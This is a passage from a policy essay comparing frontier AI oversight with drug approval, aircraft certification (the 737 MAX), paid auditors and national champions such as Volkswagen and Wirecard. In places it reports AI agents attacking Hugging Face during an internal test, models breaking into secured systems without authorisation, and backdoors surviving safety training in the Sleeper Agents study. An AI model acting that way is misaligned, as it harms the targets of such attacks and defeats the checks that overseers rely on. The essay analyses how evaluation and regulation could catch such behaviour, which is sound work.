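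They did find more serious reactions to novel drugs, and to drugs that reached the United States soon after their first launch abroad. Years of use abroad provide evidence about a drug that trials cannot. AI companies usually release a new model in most countries at once, so regulators can't learn from earlier use in another country.

Companies also compete by paying for faster review. The FDA rewards work on some neglected diseases with a sellable voucher for priority review. In 2014 Sanofi and Regeneron bought one for $67.5 million, and their new cholesterol drug reached the American market a month before Amgen's, although Amgen had applied first. Both drugs still had to pass large trials, so the race was expensive but did not obviously reduce safety. Competing over the length of the review does less damage than competing over how much to test.

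### Approval by resemblance

Fully reviewing every new version would be slow, so regulators often approve a product because it resembles one already on sale. American law lets companies sell most moderate-risk medical devices if they show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, usually without a clinical trial. The older device may have reached the market the same way.

DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip, sold in the United States from 2005, is the standard cautionary example. Its metal ball turned in a metal cup, and the joint shed metal into the surrounding tissue. About one in eight failed within five years, and DePuy recalled the design in 2010. Researchers later traced the chain of earlier devices, each judged similar to one before it, that led to the ASR XL. They found 95 devices over five decades, some of which surgeons had abandoned because they failed. Each comparison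 in such a chain can be made honestly and involve only a small change, while the last device differs greatly from the first.

It is hard to say how much worse this easier route is on average. A 2011 study by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues found that 71 per cent of the devices recalled for the most serious risks between 2005 and 2009 had used it, and 19 per cent had gone through full approval. But most devices take the easier route, so it would account for most of the recalls even if it were no more dangerous.

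Aircraft makers also rely on resemblance to approved designs. An amended type certificate lets a maker follow older rules for the parts of a design it hasn't changed. Boeing used one for the MAX, amending a certificate from 1967, and the danger came from combining the new engines with the old airframe.

AI companies would surely ask for the same treatment, since most releases are new versions of earlier models. But resemblance to an earlier model is a poor guide to safety. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was a modest revision of a model that people had used for a year. Treating every change as a new product, however, would delay safety fixes. A regulator could let a company restore an earlier version immediately and still require a new review whenever training had added new abilities.

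### What AI law required in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models trained with more than about $10^{25}$ operations. The maker of one of these larger models must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to release it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The act comes closer to requiring approval for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, where a system must pass an assessment before sale. In most of these cases the maker does the assessment itself, and the duties do not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

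California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. An earlier version of the act would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups all three with state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

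Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. The tests mostly cover forbidden political content, so they provide little information about catastrophic risk. But Chinese companies have kept releasing models quickly, which is evidence against the idea that any pre-release check would halt the industry.

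Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December. The White House's September accord is voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

### Bills before the new Congress

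Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, after a campaign in which AI mattered to many voters. Several frontier AI bills would let the government stop a model, but few would require a company to get approval before selling it.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Approval before release? | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | No | Commerce Secretary, for up to 90 days at a time |
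| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | No | Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported in September | Unclear | Yes, for unsafe models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill from 2025 | Compulsory federal testing | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in both houses | Yes, for advanced AI | Yes, with a permanent ban on superintelligence |
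| National AI Charter Act | Outline, not yet a bill | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, by federal inspectors |

The FRONTIER Act has the most bipartisan support. It would cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and require the largest developers to pay for continuing outside assessment. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, including one used only internally, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The thresholds for deaths and damage are roughly the same as in California's SB 53. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and each renewal would require a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

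The FRONTIER Act would reverse the burden of proof in drug law. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the Act would leave it on sale, whereas a system like aircraft type certification would keep it off the market. The bill is weaker in this respect than the 1938 drug law, which made companies wait 60 days before selling a new drug. An emergency order also does little to slow a race, because it doesn't delay launches. It only adds a chance of losing sales later, and only for the most extreme faults.

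The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would not cover incidents in structured testing or systems that a company does not offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

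Little is public about the Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also create a legal duty of care and override state AI laws. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes the Risk Evaluation Act, which would make the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is the bill closest to drug approval, but goes well beyond it. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads it as requiring a permit to build advanced AI at all. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators.

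The definition may be the bill's weakest point. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation as one of the definition's criteria. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all done that by September 2026. If meeting one criterion were enough, the bill would ban products already on sale.

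Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan is modelled on bank charters. Any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress and would have to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also have to pass safety tests in isolated government centres before release.

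None of these bills is close to becoming law. All of them lapse when this Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have barred states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a November rewrite would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

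Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a bill that Trump opposed would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A stop order for emergencies might get that many Republican votes, but compulsory approval of every frontier model looks much less likely to get them.

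### Ten months against seven weeks

A standard drug review takes ten months. The median leading AI model has kept first place for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about six times during a ten-month review.

A ten-month approval delay matters less if every company has to wait. The whole sequence of releases moves back, and each model still gets its seven weeks at the top. Customers would lose out by using models ten months older than they could have had, but the delay wouldn't put any company behind another.

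The problem with requiring approval before sale is that some companies do not wait for it. Epoch AI estimates that open models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. After a ten-month review, customers could download an open model six months ahead of anything a regulator had approved. Approved models would stay ahead if the review took less than four months, but a short review might miss dangers. One tester of GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only after two months.

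Approval before sale would also not cover how a company uses a model before selling it, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A long review might make this worse, because companies would be using models far more capable than anything outsiders had seen during the wait.

### What a regulator could approve instead

Governments license banks and airlines as organisations, and Jayapal's charter would do the same for AI companies. A licence does not hold up each release, so it would do little to reduce the pressure to rush a particular model. The threat of losing the licence would make a company bear more of the consequences of a disaster, but only if a regulator were willing to revoke the licence of one of the largest companies in the country.

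Requiring approval before training, rather than before sale, would deal better with dangers that arise inside the company. Only a few organisations can afford large training runs, and the computing they require makes them hard to hide. But nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so a regulator could judge only how the company plans to protect the weights, what it will monitor and when it will stop. The FDA does something similar when it reviews the plan for a human trial before deciding whether to approve the drug. Later refinement can also add abilities that the regulator did not foresee when it approved the original run.

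A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to submit one since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people. Because AI products change every few weeks, a regulator could accept a safety case for a range of models, defined by their capabilities and safeguards, and let the company release any model within that range without another review.

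It also raises the problem of resemblance again, because somebody has to decide whether a new model is still inside the range. The evidence may mislead too. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, models kept a planted fault through standard safety training, so a safety case based on passing tests could be wrong even if nobody had skimped on safety work.

Requiring a permit for the largest training runs and a safety case for release would cover both internal use and sale. Reviewing the safety case would require the most expertise from the regulator, whose staff would have to find flaws in an argument written by the company's own experts.

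### How far approval would transfer

Requiring approval before sale should affect a race in frontier AI as it does in other industries, because the effect depends only on the rule binding every rival. Neither the United States nor Europe requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The evidence that approval keeps bad products off the market is good, as thalidomide showed, but the evidence that it slows races is weaker. The most direct evidence that it slows races is Hunt's interviews, which come from an industry that had other reasons to be careful.

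Approval would also work less well for frontier AI than for drugs, because a regulator could not count on three conditions that hold for drugs. Regulators know what a drug trial should measure, they can keep an unapproved drug out of most pharmacies, and a drug does no harm while it waits in a warehouse.

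## Regulators and auditors who depend on the firms they check

A regulator that approves a product relies on evidence from the company that wants to sell it, and often on that company's staff. Private auditors usually depend on the company even more, because it hires them. The dependence takes four forms, and competition can worsen each.

| The checker depends on the firm for | How this arises | What competition adds |
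|---|---|---|
| Information | The firm runs the tests and keeps the records | The firm shares less, in case rivals learn its secrets or exploit its faults |
| Staff | The firm employs the people who do the checks, or the checker recruits from the industry | Colleagues press the checkers to meet launch dates, and rival firms bid up the pay of experts |
| Money | The firm chooses the checker and pays it | The firm can drop a strict checker for a milder one |
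| Help in writing the rules | The firm understands the product better than lawmakers do | Each firm lobbies for rules that suit it better than its rivals |

When such dependence leads a regulator to serve the industry it oversees, economists call it regulatory capture. Capture can happen without bribery, because an honest official who hears mainly from one company will tend to see problems as that company does.

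### Boeing employees who checked Boeing

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' own staff check compliance on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. The agency used to appoint individual engineers inside each company and deal with them directly. Rules it adopted in 2005 let a manufacturer run its own unit for this work and choose the members. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 employees, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it.

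The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The agency kept the items it thought most important, but it could judge importance only from what Boeing told it. Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor addition to an existing system.

The House committee that investigated the crashes found that delegates, the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, had also kept information from the agency. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software moved the tail without a command, and he judged the result catastrophic. The FAA's guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four delegates knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty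 to report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing staff outside the delegated unit withheld information too. In January 2021 the company admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Even without delegates, the FAA would still have depended on what those two pilots told it.

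Boeing also influenced the rules. In October 2018, three weeks before the first crash, a new law made it harder for the FAA to take work back from manufacturers. The New York Times reported a year later that Boeing had lobbied for those provisions and helped shape them.

Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, defended delegation in 2019 by telling senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Flying had also become much safer during decades of delegation. Competition with Airbus gave Boeing's managers reason to protect their schedule and keep a promise about simulator training, but it did not create the delegation system.

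The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's certification unit and assign advisers whom members can consult. Managers who interfere with members face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can take over a safety-critical function without a pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate approval of certain critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

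Boeing still pays the delegates. An expert panel set up by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that opportunities for it remained, particularly when managers set salaries or decided whom to lay off.

### When the customer can choose a milder auditor

An auditor who finds a fault can report it or overlook it. Let $q$ be the extra chance that the client leaves after a bad report, $F$ the value of the client's future business, $s$ the chance that somebody discovers a false report, and $C$ the cost to the auditor if they do. Overlooking the fault pays when

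$$qF > sC.$$

Competition between auditors raises $q$, because an unhappy client has somewhere else to go.

New York State lets private garages test cars' emissions but limits what they can charge, so garages can't compete on price but can still win customers by passing dirty cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The study inferred leniency from pass rates, because nobody re-tested the cars. But losing customers would give garages a reason to be lenient, and Thomas Hubbard had already found the same pattern in California, where drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that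 had failed them.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew from roughly a tenth of corporate ratings to roughly a third between the mid-1990s and mid-2000s. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) compares industries where Fitch gained more with those where it gained less. In industries where Fitch gained more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

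Becker and Milbourn's result is less certain than the one from the garages. Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues argued in 2015 that the industries where Fitch gained market share differed in other ways, and that the link between its share and inflated ratings disappeared once they controlled for those differences. Han Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more accurate after an agency paid by investors began to rate the same companies. If Becker and Milbourn's result and Xia's both hold, competition between checkers harms quality when the firms being checked pay, but can improve it when the users of the information pay.

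The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the experiment. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, they assigned auditors randomly and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff re-measured some readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. In the inequality, the reform removed most of $q$ and raised $s$.

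Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants broke the limit on particles from their chimneys. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for them, which suggests that honest audits mattered partly because an authority could act on them. The experiment changed several things together, so its results can't separate the effect of assigning auditors at random from the effect of repeat measurements.

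### Who chooses and pays the evaluators of AI

Outside evaluators of AI depend heavily on developers, who decide which evaluators to invite, which version of the model they test and for how long. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from the developers they evaluate or sell them services. Until recently, most outside tests came shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

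Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI matched the pledge. Six days after Anthropic's promise, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such access credible. They wrote that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators should also have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, control over what they publish, subject only to limited redactions, and protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unfavorable report.

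The agreements so far differ widely.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Six people with access like an employee's, but not to customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Tighter than METR's |
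| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about models used only internally |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has the strongest terms. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has, as Gyges (2026) stresses in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The essay also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant auditing a company would normally have to avoid such ties.

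METR takes no money from AI companies but uses their models for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also needs access to do its work, so $F$ is not zero even without a fee. Some evidence suggests this has not made METR timid. In August, it and Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But even an evaluator with good access depends on the company's information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report on the danger that its models could automate AI research, notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public can't see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

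The consulting firm Accenture has a much bigger stake in keeping Anthropic happy. Anthropic pays it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said the money should eventually come from a common pool or from government, which is how Gujarat's reformed audits worked. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. This appears to break the open letter's condition about other commercial business.

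In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal models. This restriction matters most, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. The full findings will, however, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

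Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property and chooses which staff Apollo may interview, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI picked credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but that the pilots fall short of what Sam Altman promised.

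Fear of rivals explains part of this caution. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. The worry is reasonable, since evaluators may need training details to judge a model's safety, and those details could also help competitors. Companies would presumably have less to fear from rivals if they all opened up on the same terms.

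Staff who talk to evaluators are vulnerable too. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. If other staff believe the two, they may tell evaluators less, even when contracts allow them to share more.

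### Accords, registers and licensed certifiers

The White House accord of 29 September encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC noted soon after the signing that the accord doesn't specify who pays the auditors, what they can see or to whom they report. Each company can therefore choose an auditor it is comfortable with. The accord may even have lowered expectations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that its pilots support its commitments under the accord. That standard is easier to meet than Altman's promise of employee-like access.

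California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report an auditor's misconduct. The register would help expose dishonest auditors, which raises $s$, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors. SB 813, another California bill, would in its 2025 form let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits.

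Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the fullest case for private oversight of AI developers. He argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI. He therefore proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, let them compete over cost and methods, and protect participating developers from liability when customers misuse their models. His proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

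The experience of New York's garages suggests that those safeguards would be the main thing keeping certifiers strict, because a developer could choose the most lenient certifier and gain legal protection as well. The state could keep a variety of methods without letting developers choose. It could license several certifiers, assign them to companies at random, pay them from an industry levy and have someone else repeat a sample of their tests. Random assignment would be less effective with only a few frontier companies than it was among hundreds of plants, since a certifier could guess that it would be assigned to the same company again.

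### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies also try to influence the rules through elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own groups to support friendly candidates in state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards. AI companies have therefore funded opposing sides, and the industry does not have a single interest.

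Anthropic has also drafted a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft builds on a framework that covers only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers.

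Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term threat of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from its developer's control. That harm would have to be roughly on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. But because the test concerns future risk, the department could cite a smaller break-in as evidence. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

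Sceptics see proposals like this as self-protection. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, told the same publication that the calls for a slower pace were suspiciously timed, coming just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting American ones. Both also think the companies' safety concerns are at least partly genuine.

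The other reading is that lawmakers need the companies' help. Few people outside the companies know how a frontier model behaves during training or which tests a model can fool, and a bill written without them might regulate the wrong thing. The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework are also evidence against a motive to keep small competitors out, because the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

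Expertise explains some parts of the draft much better than others. Anthropic's experience is more relevant to which tests a developer should run than to whether one department or several can block a model, whether a judge must agree first, or whether California can keep a stricter law. The provisions on those last three questions all protect developers. Technical knowledge isn't a reason for them, though there may be honest reasons, such as a fear that a politician would shut down a company's model out of spite.

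Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out a test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture should say what policy would serve the public, show that the actual policy moved away from that towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused the move. For AI, the evaluators' open letter is a rough benchmark for the first step. Successive drafts of a bill, with records of who asked for each change, would provide evidence for the other two.

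How a company lobbies against stricter bills would be especially informative. The self-protection reading would look weaker if Anthropic accepted a version that let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model without first going to court, as the FRONTIER Act would, and much stronger if Anthropic supported outside evaluation in public while working privately to remove the evaluators' power to publish. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and its draft borrows from the state's laws while seeking to override some of them. This fits both readings, since a company may want one national rule because it is simpler or because it is weaker.

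### How far dependence transfers

Dependence on the firm transfers strongly to frontier AI. Evaluators rely on developers for information even more than the FAA relied on Boeing, because few have a legal right to demand documents or test a model before release. The 2026 contracts are direct evidence of this reliance. Financial dependence is more mixed, since METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies, while Accenture is in a position similar to Gujarat's auditors before the reform.

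The evidence that depending on clients makes checkers lenient comes from other industries, and is strongest where clients could easily switch checkers. Nobody has repeated an AI evaluator's tests to see whether paid evaluators find fewer problems than unpaid ones, although a regulator or foundation could fund that comparison. In the published record, no AI company has dropped an evaluator for being too strict, but embedded evaluation is only a few months old and most contracts have not yet come up for renewal.

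## Leniency toward national champions

A regulator may go easy on a company it owes nothing, because ministers want the company to beat its foreign rivals. A company that a government protects for this reason is called a national champion. Its success brings jobs, tax revenue and prestige, and a government that halts its product loses some of those benefits. Governments can also use foreign competition as an excuse for leniency, since the customers the company loses may go abroad.

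Suppose that enforcing a safety rule would prevent harm worth $H$ to a country's own residents, cost customers $c$ in disruption, and cost the firm sales worth $S$, of which a share $f$ would go to foreign firms. A government that gives weight $b$ to sales lost abroad enforces the rule only if

$$H > c + b f S.$$

If customers would switch to another domestic firm, $f$ is zero and this motive for leniency disappears. The formula leaves out harm to people in other countries, so a government has most reason to be lenient with a firm that exports most of its output.

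Favoring a national champion is different from regulatory capture. A captured regulator tends to go easy on the whole industry it oversees, even in a market with no imports. A government that protects a champion treats it better than a foreign firm with the same fault, and may overrule regulators who are not captured to do so. The two often occur together, as they may have at Boeing.

### Who grounded the 737 MAX first

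The second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on Sunday 10 March 2019. Regulators reached different decisions over the next three days.

| Date | Grounded or barred the MAX | Position of the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia | The aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, then the whole European Union | No basis for a grounding |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States | Grounded after new evidence |

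China's regulator pointed out that both aircraft were nearly new and had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA said it would act on data, and its acting head, Daniel Elwell, found no data linking the crashes until investigators had better satellite tracking and wreckage from the site.

Some evidence suggests that the US government favoured Boeing. Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Trump on 12 March 2019 to assure him that the 737 MAX was safe, and Trump announced the grounding himself the next day. The FAA also had its staff's estimate of about 15 more crashes without a fix, which makes its claim that it had "no basis" for grounding the aircraft hard to accept.

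But Canada waited almost as long as the United States to ground the 737 MAX, even though workers in Quebec assemble the Airbus A220, which competes with the smallest 737s. That suggests a cautious regulator could have reached the FAA's position without favoring Boeing. Some of those that acted first had commercial interests too. Europe is home to Airbus, and a Chinese state company was developing a competitor to the 737. But Chinese airlines flew about a quarter of all MAX aircraft, so the grounding was expensive for China, and its own airliner carried no paying passengers until 2023. Singapore and Australia make no airliners and still acted a day before the FAA.

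Nobody died in a MAX during those three days. The harmful delay came earlier, in the four months between the crashes, when regulators everywhere let the aircraft fly. Foreign regulators had little reason to favour Boeing and probably relied on the FAA, the only regulator that had the estimate of future crashes.

### Germany and Volkswagen

Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, approved most of Volkswagen's cars. Under the rules at the time, one country's approval let a carmaker sell throughout the EU, and only that country could withdraw it.

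The German government openly defended its carmakers. The state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of Volkswagen's votes, and in 2013 Angela Merkel's government got the European Union to delay carbon dioxide limits that negotiators had already agreed on. European Commission scientists had reported that diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, but Germany did not follow this up. American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in September 2015.

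Germany's response after that was mixed. The KBA rejected Volkswagen's offer of a voluntary recall and ordered a compulsory one for 2.4 million cars in Germany. But in December 2016 the Commission began legal action against Germany for imposing no penalty. Prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018 over 10.7 million cars, or about €93 a car. American civil and criminal penalties came to $4.3 billion for about 590,000 cars, or roughly $7,300 each, and Volkswagen paid American owners separately.

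That gap overstates the leniency, because German law capped the punitive part of the fine at €5 million and the rest recovered Volkswagen's gains. European rules also relied on laboratory tests and let carmakers reduce emission controls to protect the engine. Regulators could have missed the cheating because they lacked equipment and did not suspect it. Leniency better explains what they did once they knew. In 2023 a German court ruled that the KBA should not have approved the software Volkswagen installed to correct the fault, because the software still reduced emission controls in ordinary weather.

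American regulators might have been harsher on Volkswagen because it was foreign, but they also won $1.675 billion from Cummins, an American engine maker, for cheating on emissions.

### Germany and Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that investors saw as the country's answer to Silicon Valley. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected fraud in Wirecard's Singapore office, and Singapore's police raided the office on 8 February. Ten days later BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned investors from placing new bets that Wirecard's shares would fall, citing the company's importance to the economy. BaFin had never before banned such bets against an individual company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several investors for suspected market manipulation.

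In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing, and it collapsed within days. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September.

BaFin relied on Wirecard's national importance, and Merkel supported the company's expansion plans on a visit to Beijing in September 2019. Both are evidence of favour. European regulators who reviewed BaFin's work later found a heightened risk that the finance ministry could influence it. But BaFin had some reason to suspect market manipulation, because investors had attacked Wirecard before and a German court had convicted people of manipulation after an episode in 2008. BaFin also classed Wirecard as a technology company, supervised only its banking arm, and left the review of its accounts to a small private panel. It probably missed the fraud through incompetence, but favour helps explain why it pursued Wirecard's critics, who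 were largely foreign newspapers and funds and so were easier to see as attackers of a German success.

### Foreign regulators as a check

A foreign government has less reason to protect another country's champion, and a firm that wants to export there has to meet that government's standard. If making separate versions is expensive, the firm may build every unit to the strictest standard it faces.

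The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had approved the MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work. After the crashes, it refused to rely on the FAA that way again. Its head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in September 2019 that EASA would approve the design changes itself and review the flight controls more broadly than the FAA planned to. European pilots flew their own tests. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020 and EASA on 27 January 2021.

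EASA also obtained changes beyond those the FAA required. Boeing agreed to develop an additional source of data on the wing's angle to the air, and European crews could disable a false stall warning that had distracted the pilots in both crashes. In December 2022 Congress required both kinds of protection on the US MAX fleet, with a deadline tied to the approval of a later version of the plane, so EASA's demands also raised the standard for American passengers.

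Governments can also abuse the check. If a ban would shift sales worth $G$ to a domestic firm, the government gains from enforcing it even when $H$ is zero. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX only in January 2023, two years after European airlines did. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that China had told its airlines to stop taking Boeing deliveries during a tariff dispute. It is hard to tell how much of China's longer delay was due to caution.

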